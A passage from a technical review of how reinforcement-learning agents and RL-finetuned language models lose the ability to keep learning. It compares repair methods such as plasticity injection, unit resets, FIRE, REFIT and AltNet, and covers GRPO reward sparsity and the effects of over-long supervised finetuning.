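Comparing networks with fresh starts is more relevant to plasticity. On photographs with random labels, a newly initialised NeuMoSync network averaged 10.7% accuracy over the first fifth of a task's training, compared with 12.1% for continual backpropagation. After training on earlier tasks, NeuMoSync averaged 16.1% and continual backpropagation 14.2%. NeuMoSync therefore learned more slowly than continual backpropagation from a fresh start but faster after earlier tasks, which is the opposite of a loss of plasticity over that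 short period of training.

NeuMoSync needs no meta-training phase and no knowledge of future tasks or of when tasks change. Its controller added 5–8% to the number of weights in the small networks and roughly doubled the time for a forward pass. On a larger image network, an 18-layer ResNet, a version that samples only a tenth of the units took 202 milliseconds per batch, compared with 86 for the plain network. This version also scored higher, but none of the other methods clearly lost plasticity, so the result is weak evidence that NeuMoSync preserves it. All these experiments used image classification, not reinforcement learning.

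## Resetting or replacing parts of a trained policy

Meta-learning, learned optimisers and NeuMoSync only help if they are used while a policy trains. Someone who has a policy that has already lost plasticity has to change the trained network itself. The options range from adding new weights beside the old ones to replacing every weight.

| Change | What it keeps | What it discards | Immediate drop in return |
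|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity injection | The network's current outputs | Nothing, but part of the old network stops learning | None |
| Resetting little-used units | All other units | The units that contribute least | Usually small |
| Shrink and perturb | The rough pattern of the weights | Some of their size and fine detail | Slight to severe, depending on the settings |
| FIRE | The directions in which each layer responds | Differences in how strongly it responds to them | Slight or none in image tests |
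| REFIT | The policy's behaviour and the critic | All the policy's weights | Small, from copying errors |
| Full reset | Stored experience, if there is any | All weights | Back to the level of an untrained policy |

### Plasticity injection

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, split a network into its early layers, $\phi$, and a head made up of the remaining layers. They freeze the old head $h_\theta$ and add two new heads with identical random weights. One of these, $\theta_1'$, learns, and the other, $\theta_2'$, stays frozen. The output becomes

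$$h_{\theta}(\phi(x)) + h_{\theta_1'}(\phi(x)) - h_{\theta_2'}(\phi(x)).$$

Suppose the old head of a critic estimates a return of 3.2 and each new head outputs 0.7. The total is $3.2 + 0.7 - 0.7 = 3.2$. The two new heads cancel in every state, whatever their random weights, so the estimate doesn't change at the moment of injection. If training then moves the first new head to 1.1, the estimate becomes 3.6. The number of trainable weights stays the same, but the network must now store and run three heads.

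Injection doesn't change the agent's behaviour when it is applied, so any later improvement is unlikely to come from a burst of new exploration. This makes injection useful for diagnosing lost plasticity as well as repairing it. The researchers tested it on value-based agents that played 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three seeds per game. Agents had stopped improving in both Phoenix and Assault. Injection doubled the final return in Phoenix but made no difference in Assault, where the obstacle was exploration. At about 2,800 points, Assault starts to require an action the agent had not needed before.

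A single injection after 50 million frames gave an overall score about 20% higher than resets, shrink and perturb, or widening the network. None of these clearly beat the untreated agent. The benefit of injection increased with the learning rate and the number of updates per step, and decreased with network size.

Plasticity injection leaves the early layers unchanged, so it may not help if those layers have lost plasticity. This may be why it failed in Juliani and Ash's mazes. Injection also preserves existing errors. If a critic's estimates have diverged to 10,000, the frozen head keeps producing values of that size, and the new head has to learn to cancel them.

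### Replacing units a few at a time

ReDo, the method that Sokar and colleagues based on their dormancy score, gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. A reset unit contributes nothing at first, so the reset changes the network's output only by removing the unit's old contribution. If the reset unit fires on some states, its outgoing weights receive a gradient. Once they are no longer zero, its incoming weights can learn too.

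Activity is an imperfect guide to a unit's usefulness, because a weak signal can matter if the next layer amplifies it. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, use a score that includes the outgoing weights. In their method, continual backpropagation, the utility of a unit with activation $h_i$ and outgoing weights $w_{ik}$ is a running average:

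$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|.$$

A unit with an activation of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 2 and −1 settles at a utility of 0.3. A unit with an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and −0.02 settles at 0.06. Continual backpropagation would replace the second unit first, although it is 20 times more active.

After each weight update, the method does the following in every hidden layer:

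1. Count the units that are older than a maturity threshold, multiply by the replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
2. When the total exceeds 1, replace the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtract 1 from the total.
3. Give the new unit random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero and an age of zero.

The maturity threshold protects new units, which start with zero utility and would otherwise be replaced next. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Dohare and colleagues used layers of 256 units, a replacement rate of 0.0001 and a threshold of 10,000 updates. If all the units are mature, this replaces $256 \times 0.0001 = 0.0256$ units per layer per update, or about one every 39 updates. In the long run the rate halves, because about half the units are below the threshold at any time. These settings replace units quite quickly, which may be why the results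 were sensitive to the replacement rate.

The main test used a four-legged robot on ground with changing friction, and results were averaged over 100 runs. Ordinary PPO did well until the friction first changed, at two million steps, and then got steadily worse. Continual backpropagation with a small weight penalty largely preserved the ability to adapt, as did a stronger weight penalty alone. When the friction stayed constant, ordinary PPO improved for about three million steps, and then its performance collapsed. By 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode, while the version with continual backpropagation kept improving throughout the 50 million steps of training.

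The weight penalty alone had to be ten times stronger than in the combination, which held the policy at a mediocre gait. On a simulated two-legged walker, the penalty alone also allowed some decline that the combination prevented. ReDo, tried on the four-legged robot with 15 different settings, did better than ordinary PPO but worse than the penalty alone.

These results don't show how much continual backpropagation achieves by itself, because the researchers report it only with the penalty. Without the penalty, its performance depended too heavily on the settings. The methods may also have differed in how widely the robot kept exploring, as in Grieco and colleagues' tests.

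All these experiments used continual backpropagation from the start, so they also don't show whether it can restore plasticity to a policy that has already lost it. Dohare and colleagues expect only a modest benefit for ordinary finetuning, which involves few changes of task. When they trained networks to classify photographs and gradually added classes, a network that kept its weights did better than networks retrained from scratch until it had learned 40 classes.

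Resetting units can also make forgetting worse, because a unit's utility depends only on current data. If a robot is relearning the near half of a maze, the units it needs in the far half may contribute little and be among the first reset.

### Shrink and perturb

Shrink and perturb changes every weight at once. It multiplies each by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 and adds random noise:

$$w \leftarrow \lambda w + \epsilon.$$

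With $\lambda = 0.8$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a weight of 2.0 becomes about 1.6, give or take 0.05. A weight of 0.02 becomes 0.016 plus noise that is typically about three times as large. Large weights therefore keep their sign and rough size, while small ones become almost random.

Shrinking the weights can change a policy's behaviour more than the shrink factor suggests. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, shrinking all the weights to 80% multiplies the output by $0.8^3 = 0.512$. Suppose a policy chooses between left and right, and its output for left is higher by 4, which gives left a probability of 98%. After shrinking, the gap is 2.05 and the probability is 89%. The chance of making 15 such moves correctly in a row falls from 76% to 16%, even before any noise is added. A policy that always takes the move with the highest output would behave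 the same after shrinking, and layer normalisation would cancel most of the shrinking.

In this network, shrinking alone cannot revive a dead unit, because it doesn't change the sign of any unit's input. Only the noise can do that, so the amount of noise matters. In a test on digits with shuffled pixels, Dohare and colleagues found that too much noise made the loss of plasticity much worse and too little had no effect.

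The method is this sensitive when it runs after every update because the noise accumulates. A weight that receives no gradient ends up with a standard deviation of $\sigma / \sqrt{1 - \lambda^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added each time. With $\lambda = 0.9999$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, that is 0.07, close to a typical initial weight in a layer with 256 inputs. With $\sigma = 0.01$, it is 0.7, about ten times too large.

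### FIRE

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, try to avoid this tuning. They replace each weight matrix $W$ with the closest matrix whose singular values are all 1:

$$\widetilde{W} = W (W^\top W)^{-1/2}.$$

This is equivalent to SingularClip with its range narrowed to a single value. The matrix keeps its singular vectors, but its singular values all become equal.

Computing the formula exactly is expensive, so FIRE divides $W$ by its overall size and then repeats a cheap step:

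$$X \leftarrow 1.5X - 0.5\,X X^\top X.$$

Each step changes a singular value $s$ to $1.5s - 0.5s^3$, which moves it towards 1. For a matrix with singular values of 4, 1 and 0.01, the values are first scaled to 0.97, 0.24 and 0.0024. After five steps they are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.02. The smallest value is still far from 1 and needs about 16 steps to exceed 0.95. But five steps were enough for strong gains in an image test, which suggests that the singular values don't need to be completely equal.

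Han and colleagues prove that moving the singular values of a weight matrix $W$ towards 1 lowers an upper bound on curvature and raises a lower bound on effective rank. They also prove that if $\varepsilon$, the norm of $W^\top W - I$, is below 1, every unit's dormancy score lies between $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)}$ and its reciprocal. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, each unit's average activation magnitude is between half and twice the layer's average. The dormancy proof assumes inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, which activations deep in a trained network rarely resemble.

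On image tasks with a growing dataset, full resets caused a sharp drop in accuracy, while FIRE caused a slight drop or none. Shrink and perturb also avoided the drop but recovered less plasticity. Methods that replace single units did poorly. The researchers suggest that such methods restore the ability to fit new data but do little for performance on unseen data.

In the reinforcement learning tests, each method changed the network once, halfway through training, starting from the same weights and stored experience. FIRE beat shrink and perturb in all three Atari games. It beat a full reset in one game and had similar results in the other two. On three tasks with a simulated humanoid, shrink and perturb was competitive with FIRE, and plasticity injection did poorly throughout. FIRE adds less than 1% to training time. Its main limitation is that the experiments assume continued access to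 old data, which a PPO agent normally discards.

### REFIT: new weights with the old behaviour

Huang and colleagues found that the longer a policy was pretrained on a fixed dataset, the less it improved online, and they proposed REFIT (September 2026) as a remedy. The fraction of active units also fell during pretraining, and policies with more active units tended to improve more online.

REFIT keeps what the policy does and replaces the weights that do it:

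1. Create a new policy with random weights and freeze a random half of the units in each layer.
2. Train the other half for 100,000 updates to reproduce the old policy's actions on states from the dataset, minimising the squared difference.
3. Unfreeze everything and continue training online with the new policy and the old critic.

The frozen half still affects the output during copying, but its weights stay at their initial values, so they are still untrained when online training begins. Like ITER, REFIT copies behaviour into new weights, but it copies only the policy. When Huang and colleagues also copied the critic, the return dropped sharply at the start of online training.

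The experiments tested REFIT with two algorithms for offline-to-online training. IQL avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the dataset, and Cal-QL estimates such values cautiously. The table shows normalised scores after 300,000 online steps, averaged over five seeds. The first two rows are totals for several tasks.

| Tasks | IQL | IQL with REFIT | Cal-QL | Cal-QL with REFIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
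| Four mazes | 244.4 | 304.8 | 309.6 | 350.0 |
| Nine walking and running tasks | 409.0 | 537.1 | 492.7 | 555.8 |
| Moving a cube | 70.7 | 81.1 | 15.8 | 79.6 |
| Solving a button puzzle | 25.3 | 98.6 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Manipulating several objects | 76.7 | 96.9 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| All 16 tasks | 826.1 | 1,118.5 | 831.3 | 1,000.4 |

With IQL, REFIT improved the average score on every task. With Cal-QL, it improved the score on 13 of 16 tasks, and the cube-moving task alone accounted for more than a third of the overall gain. The largest drop, from 65.3 to 51.1, was on a half-cheetah task with data from a mediocre policy. The score on a related half-cheetah task fell from 58.9 to 55.8, although the researchers had chosen a lower share of frozen units for the half-cheetah. Both versions of Cal-QL nearly always failed on the object task, possibly because of the old critic, which REFIT does not repair.

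A comparison on six tasks with IQL separates the effects of the method's steps. The setup in its second row is close to a fresh start, with the policy starting from random weights and the critic from its pretrained weights.

| Policy at the start of online training | Total, six tasks | Maze from the pretraining experiment | Half-cheetah with random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 362.0 | 76.2 | 13.8 |
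| New random policy | 401.6 | 71.2 | 38.6 |
| New policy that copies the old one, nothing frozen | 445.4 | 83.5 | 45.7 |
| Full REFIT | 471.7 | 86.6 | 46.3 |

On the half-cheetah, the old policy finished about 25 points below the one that started from random weights, a clear loss of plasticity. In the maze, the old policy finished slightly higher. Extra pretraining had slowed learning in the maze, but after the usual one million pretraining steps, the old weights were still no worse a starting point than random ones. REFIT outperformed both, so a policy can benefit from new weights even when it does no worse than one trained from scratch.

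### Do active units explain the effect?

The correlation between active units and later improvement is weak evidence that active units cause the improvement. The experimenters varied the length of pretraining, which can also change the weight norm, the rank of the features and much else. REFIT also changes several of these at once. It sharply reduced the weight norm, and on several tasks it raised the effective rank.

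A new policy starts with a wider action distribution than the old one, so REFIT's gain could have come from exploration alone. Huang and colleagues tested this by copying the old width into the new policy. The total on four tasks was 267.7, compared with 272.1 for ordinary REFIT, so exploration explains little of the gain.

Other results suggest that active units aren't enough. A new random policy should have plenty of them, but it scored far below REFIT because it lacked the old behaviour. Another test froze part of the policy during pretraining and made it trainable only online. On the half-cheetah with random data, this scored 14.7, almost the same as ordinary finetuning, so unfreezing the untouched weights didn't restore the network's ability to learn.

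To test directly whether unit activity affects later improvement, one could take policies with the same amount of pretraining and change only how often their units fire, for example by shifting thresholds as *Load Balancing Neurons* does. Each policy's original behaviour would then be copied back before online training. If the policies with more active units still improved more, that would be good evidence that unit activity is a cause. So far, the experiments show that replacing the weights helps, but not which property of the old weights was harmful.

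### Full resets behind a working policy

A full reset removes every form of rigidity, along with everything the policy has learned. Off-policy agents can recover because they relearn from stored experience. PPO agents store little or no experience, so Dohare and colleagues consider full resets impractical for them. Reset and Distill nonetheless trains a new network for each task.

*AltNet* avoids the performance drop that follows a reset by using two networks. The active one acts in the environment, and the passive one learns from the same experience. At fixed intervals, the method resets the active network to new random weights and swaps the two roles, so the reset network trains before it acts again. With one update per environment step, the networks swap every 100,000 steps.

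The experiments used SAC on four simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each. These are average returns over a million steps of training:

| Updates per step | SAC | Ordinary full resets | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 467 | 543 |
| 4 | 409 | 565 | 617 |

Ordinary resets made the return collapse repeatedly, most visibly with one update per step, while AltNet's return rose smoothly. Halving the size of AltNet's networks to match SAC's total number of weights barely changed the result. Storing 400,000 steps of experience instead of a million lowered returns, as did stopping the resets after 400,000 steps.

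AltNet also worked with PPO on a four-legged robot, where ordinary PPO peaked and then declined. The passive network learned from the active network's new episodes, and AltNet reached nearly twice the return of ordinary PPO over ten million steps.

None of these agents moved to a new context, but the same arrangement would suit an agent that did. The old policy would keep the robot working while a new network trained on its data, and the two would swap roles once the new network was good enough. But the new network would be limited by the old policy's behavior. If the old policy always takes the long route, for example, the stored data contain no examples of the short one.

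### An archive of varied policies

Keeping only the policy that did best on the old task assumes it is also the best starting point for the next one. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) tested this assumption with TeLAPA, which stores up to 384 policies per task. TeLAPA trains one policy with PPO, makes many randomly altered copies, and keeps those that perform well but behave differently from one another. A separate network, trained on recorded episodes, measures how different the behaviours are.

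When a new task arrives, TeLAPA picks a varied set of candidates from all its archives and trains each briefly. It keeps those whose final performance is close to the best and, among these, favors the one that improved most. For example, if candidate A goes from 0.30 to 0.42 and candidate B from 0.10 to 0.40, TeLAPA would probably choose B, because it finishes close to A and improved more.

In 35.5% of the pairs of old and new tasks, some other policy that was good at the old task did better on the new one than the old task's best policy. That figure is probably too high, because it compares one policy with the best of many, which will often win by luck when scores are noisy. But even among policies that behaved much like the old task's best policy, some transferred better and some worse.

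The researchers ran each method 20 times. Each run went through five small grid worlds in sequence, then visited each one again. The right-hand column gives the number of steps needed to reach a target success rate.

| Method | Average success rate | Million steps to target |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start every time | 0.374 | 7.75 |
| Finetuning | 0.588 | 6.55 |
| Shrink and perturb | 0.586 | 6.30 |
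| One stored policy per task | 0.525 | 5.49 |
| TeLAPA | 0.706 | 3.35 |

Finetuning did better than a fresh start here, so there was no overall loss of plasticity for TeLAPA to repair. TeLAPA's lead is evidence that choosing a good starting point matters, but it doesn't show that the archive keeps networks trainable. TeLAPA also did not reduce forgetting. It took 1.3 times as long as finetuning, and its memory use peaked at about 53 gigabytes.

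### Testing the starting points first

*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents FAME, a method that chooses between three starting points: the latest policy, a consolidated policy that imitates what the agent did in all earlier tasks, and random weights. FAME builds the consolidated policy by storing a small sample of states and actions from the end of each task and training one network to reproduce the actions.

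At the start of each robot-arm task in Meta-World, FAME runs all three policies for ten episodes and continues training the one with the highest return. It adds these episodes to the replay buffer, so they are also used for training. In a series of simplified Atari games, FAME chose the consolidated policy 95.1% of the time when a game had appeared before. When a game was new, it chose random weights more often than either of the other two options.

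On Meta-World, Sun and colleagues scored how quickly each method learned new tasks, where zero means as quickly as from a fresh start. Plain finetuning scored −0.265, while two versions of FAME scored 0.022 and −0.003. FAME's test therefore avoided the slowdown caused by finetuning, but old knowledge hardly sped up new learning. FAME's final success rate across all tasks was 0.73 to 0.77, compared with 0.09 for resets, mostly because its consolidated policy retained what it had learned on earlier tasks.

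FAME's test compares returns before any training, so a policy that learns poorly can still score highest. In the earlier worked example with 100 mazes, the test would almost certainly have chosen the finetuned policy, which ended up performing much worse than the fresh start. If rewards are rare, all three policies may score zero, and the test can't distinguish them. TeLAPA's short training runs predict later learning better, though they take more compute. FAME also requires knowing when the task has changed.

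### Choosing a repair for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot trained with SAC has moved to a new building. After two million steps of finetuning, it completes 55% of its deliveries. In simulation, a policy trained from scratch for the same number of steps completes 70%. The robot makes real deliveries while it learns, so its success rate must not fall below 45%. These numbers are invented.

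1. Check for simpler problems. Restoring the original action spread gives 56%, and a new critic gives 57%, so neither explains the gap.
2. Find the rigid network. After plasticity injection into a copy of the critic, the success rate reaches 56%. Injection into the policy raises it to 63%, which points to the policy.
3. Rule out repairs that the situation doesn't allow. A full reset would drop the robot to almost zero, so a new network has to train behind the old one. With PPO and no stored data, that option would be less attractive, and REFIT would need newly recorded states.
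4. Start one branch for each remaining option from the same saved weights, with the same stored data and several seeds, and run the branches in simulation.

| Branch | Lowest success rate | After 0.5 million steps | After 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 54% | 55% | 56% |
| Injection into the policy | 55% | 63% | 64% |
| Shrink and perturb | 31% | 57% | 66% |
| FIRE on the policy | 47% | 61% | 68% |
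| REFIT | 51% | 64% | 73% |
| New network behind the old policy | 54% | 55% | 71% |

Shrink and perturb breaks the 45% limit. If the robot has only half a million steps, injection is the safest choice because it performs about as well as REFIT and causes no drop. With two million steps, REFIT performs best, though its lead over the new network may be due to chance.

5. Repeat the best two branches with new seeds before choosing. The winner of six noisy comparisons usually looks better than it is. If the two remain level, the extra cost of running two networks favours REFIT.

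## Finetuning language models with reinforcement learning

A language model is also a policy. It observes a prompt and the text it has written so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of one). In reinforcement learning, a checker scores the finished answer, for example with 1 if a mathematical result is correct and 0 if not. Restarting from random weights is rarely practical, because the model would first have to repeat pretraining on trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights of these models fairly little. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that it moved the weights of a heavily finetuned model much less than the preceding supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model imitates worked answers.

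The rewards can also fail to teach anything. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in eight is correct, the average is 0.125, so the correct answer scores 0.875 and each wrong one −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the question contributes no gradient. For an answer that succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $g$ answers contains no success with probability

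$$(1-p)^g.$$

If a model answers correctly with probability $p = 0.02$ and is sampled in groups of $g = 8$, about 85% of groups contain no correct answer and so provide no learning signal. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups of eight carry no signal once $p$ falls below 0.083. A model can therefore show a flat learning curve even when its weights are fully trainable.

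### Fast prompts and slow weights

In May 2026, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, tested a way to reduce how much the weights have to absorb. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, puts quick, task-specific adaptation into prompts and leaves slower learning to the weights. It alternates between two steps:

1. A second language model, GPT-5.2, reads some of the policy's answers and proposes edits to its prompts. A search procedure called GEPA tests the edits and keeps four or eight prompts that work well on different questions.
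2. Reinforcement learning updates the weights for six steps. The policy answers each question eight times, with the answers divided equally among the prompts, and the algorithm compares all eight with one another.

Most experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and sampled 256 answers per step. For mathematics, the team first finetuned Qwen3-8B-Base on worked solutions, then sampled 512 answers per step during reinforcement learning. The table compares the method with reinforcement learning alone. The ceilings come from curves fitted to the accuracy measured during training.

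| Task | Fitted ceiling: RL alone / fast-slow | Reduction in steps to reach RL's peak | Reduction in sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output (CodeIO) | 43.0% / 47.4% | 3.0 times | 51% |
| Competition mathematics | 46.4% / 49.2% | 1.4 times | 16% |
| Finding evidence for a factual claim (HoVer-hard) | 17.3% / 25.0% | 3.0 times | 51% |

The last column includes the extra answers that the prompt search needs. At equal reward, the fast-slow models' outputs also stayed closer to those of the original model, with a KL divergence up to 70% lower.

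To test plasticity, Tiwari and colleagues first trained models on mathematics or physics with one of the two methods. They then trained each model on HoVer-hard for 400 steps with ordinary reinforcement learning, so prompt search could not help during the second task. A third run started from the model as it was before the first task.

After training on mathematics, the model trained by reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% accuracy on HoVer-hard within 40 steps and stayed there. The fast-slow model nearly matched the accuracy of the run that had skipped mathematics. After training on physics, the difference between the two methods was much smaller, with final accuracies of 19.9% for reinforcement learning alone and 24.2% for fast-slow training.

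In another experiment, each method trained a single model on HoVer, CodeIO and physics, with 200 steps per task. Reinforcement learning alone raised CodeIO accuracy from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%, while fast-slow training reached 39.8%. The fast-slow model kept its optimised prompts here, so the gap reflects better prompts as well as any difference in the weights.

### Lost plasticity or lost exploration?

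The collapse after training on mathematics is a loss of plasticity in the broad sense, because the model did worse than one that wasn't trained on mathematics first. But it doesn't show that the weights had become hard to train. Training on mathematics may have left the model unable to produce any successful search queries for HoVer-hard, in which case reinforcement learning would have had no successes to reinforce.

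Tiwari and colleagues give an example of this in a model they had not yet trained, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model had to find a path through a graph with 25 branches at the start, and at first it solved none of 50 problems in 16 attempts each. With reinforcement learning alone, its reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps, while with fast-slow training it began to earn rewards around step 50. The edited prompts in fast-slow training produced a few early successes, which the weight updates could then reinforce.

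Several results from the task sequences also fit a shortage of reward better than a general loss of trainability:

- Optimising the prompt once at the start of each task raised final CodeIO accuracy from 20.4% to 34.2%. Part of this gain may come directly from the prompt, since an optimised prompt alone had raised the original model's accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%.
- Mixing in questions from earlier tasks gave 19.1%, and penalising drift from the original model gave 20.2%. Neither supplies correct answers to the new questions.
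- With the order reversed, reinforcement learning alone learned HoVer better as its third task than fast-slow training did, with 49.0% against 45.6%.
- In a sequence of six smaller tasks with Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning alone learned every task within 100 steps.

Lost exploration therefore explains the results at least as well as rigid weights do. One could test this directly by training copies of the collapsed model and the original on the same correct HoVer-hard answers with supervised learning. If both learned equally fast, the collapsed model's weights would still be plastic. Tiwari and colleagues did not run this test.

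### Forgetting caused by the policy's own changes

A model can also lose its reward signal while training on a fixed set of questions. As the policy changes, it samples different answers, and the set of questions it gets right only some of the time changes too. Shen, Milani and colleagues studied the resulting forgetting in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026).

They split the change in accuracy into the best improvement reached so far and how much of that improvement has since been lost. Suppose the model solves a question in 10% of attempts at first, 70% halfway through training and 50% at the end. The attained gain is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 20 and the net gain is 40. Average accuracy over many questions can rise steadily while accuracy on some of them falls.

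To isolate the effect of the changing data, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from a GRPO run and used them for supervised finetuning of two copies of the original model. They trained one copy on the answers in the order the policy had produced them, and the other on the same answers shuffled. The ordered copy had a larger unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject, and lower final accuracy in four of them. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. So the order of the data was enough to increase forgetting without the other features of reinforcement learning.

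In the most relevant case for finetuning, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Cryptarithm, a set of number puzzles. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model largely stopped improving within 150 steps and finished at 31.8% accuracy. The share of training questions that gave any learning signal fell to almost zero, as the model forgot puzzles it had solved and stopped sampling their solutions. Adding a small supervised loss on stored correct answers raised final accuracy to 58.6%.

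Replay worked here because it supplied correct answers to the puzzles being learned. Questions from earlier tasks could not supply correct answers for CodeIO. But replay ran throughout training, so it might also have kept the weights easier to train. Restarting training from the stalled model, with and without replay, would show whether that model could still learn.

### Too much supervised finetuning

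Many developers finetune a model on worked answers before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested how long this stage should last by training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematical solutions for 2 or 32 epochs (passes through the data). The model trained for 32 epochs scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning (15.8% versus 15.2%) but improved less during it.

The heavily trained model had an average entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 epochs. Lower entropy means that the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. If there were only two possible tokens, these values would correspond to probabilities of about 99.6% and 95.5% for the more likely one. During reinforcement learning, the heavily trained model had larger gradients, but its weights moved less. This could happen if the gradients pointed in different directions from batch to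 batch, because they would partly cancel in the optimiser's averages.

Liu and colleagues' repair moves every weight part of the way back towards its value before supervised finetuning:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{finetuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that had gone from 0.2 to 1.0 returns to 0.6. The method then restores the units most responsible for overconfident predictions to their original values. The method improved later reinforcement learning on mathematics and agent tasks. But it also made the outputs more varied, so the improvement could have come from better exploration, as it did when Grieco and colleagues made PPO's actions more varied in control tasks.

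Aphale and Liu compared more stopping points on programming problems, using the same 400 steps of GRPO and three seeds for each. The table shows the shortest and longest supervised stages. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers is correct.

| Model and epochs of supervised finetuning | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
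|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 1.0 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 5.8 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

For Qwen, the checkpoint that looked best before reinforcement learning had the lowest peak. In the run that Aphale and Liu describe in detail, this checkpoint's pass@1 fell to 0.020 by step 200, well below the 0.083 threshold under which most groups contain no correct answer. DeepSeek started far above that threshold and did not decline this way.

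The size of the Qwen effect is uncertain. In a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 after training was 0.597 for the shortest supervised stage and 0.553 for the longest, a much smaller gap than the one between the peaks. Reinforcement learning lowered pass@10 for all five Qwen checkpoints in that evaluation.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) supports the more general warning that scores after supervised finetuning can be misleading. Loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k for large $k$ predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than those scores did. The experiments covered Llama 3, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3 models and took over a million GPU hours.

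### Model size and the length of pretraining

A larger network might have enough spare capacity to avoid losing plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026), using eight models with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. The models were trained to predict the next token, without reinforcement learning.

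Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the experimenters trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages, and recorded the area under its loss curve, which is smaller when the model learns faster. They reset the optimiser for every language, so its averages from earlier languages cannot explain a decline in learning speed.

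Learning other languages at first helped most of the models with Vietnamese, but eventually the area began to grow again in every model. The table shows when this happened, measured in tasks, where each task is a 5-billion-token block in one language.

| Parameters (millions) | 5 | 12 | 27 | 39 | 53 | 83 | 106 | 314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks before the decline | 6 | 6 | 16 | 18 | 54 | 54 | 62 | 118 |

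Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fit the onset $T$ to the number of parameters $P$ with

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}.$$

Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. They conclude that enlarging it gives diminishing returns, but eight points are not enough to establish this. The exponent's standard error is 0.10, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.58 to 1.08. That interval includes 1, so the delay might grow in proportion to size.

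The onset marks the point where further training stops helping, which can come well before a model learns Vietnamese more slowly than one trained from scratch. The changes were also small, with the 314-million-parameter model's area down by just over 1.5% at its best.

The 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline does not require abrupt switches between languages. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become slower at learning than it was at the first test, compared with 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated. None of weight size, dormant units or two measures of attention consistently tracked the decline.

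The largest model here is about 25 times smaller than Qwen3-8B and roughly a thousand times smaller than deployed models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Extrapolated to larger models, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for one billion parameters and after about 9 trillion tokens for seven billion.

Those predictions agree roughly with earlier results on larger models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports finetuning saved versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before finetuning. The paper found no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

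Much of this damage was forgetting. When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the models pretrained for longer lost more of their language ability. Finetuning had a similar effect. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but could leave the model worse at the new task. With tuned learning rates, very long pretraining worsened performance on the finetuning task itself for two of six datasets. Forgetting of general text does not directly explain this result. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

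How well a model finetunes depends on the settings used in pretraining as well as its length. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after supervised finetuning on reasoning tasks. These tests also did not include reinforcement learning.

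### Control runs without a fresh start

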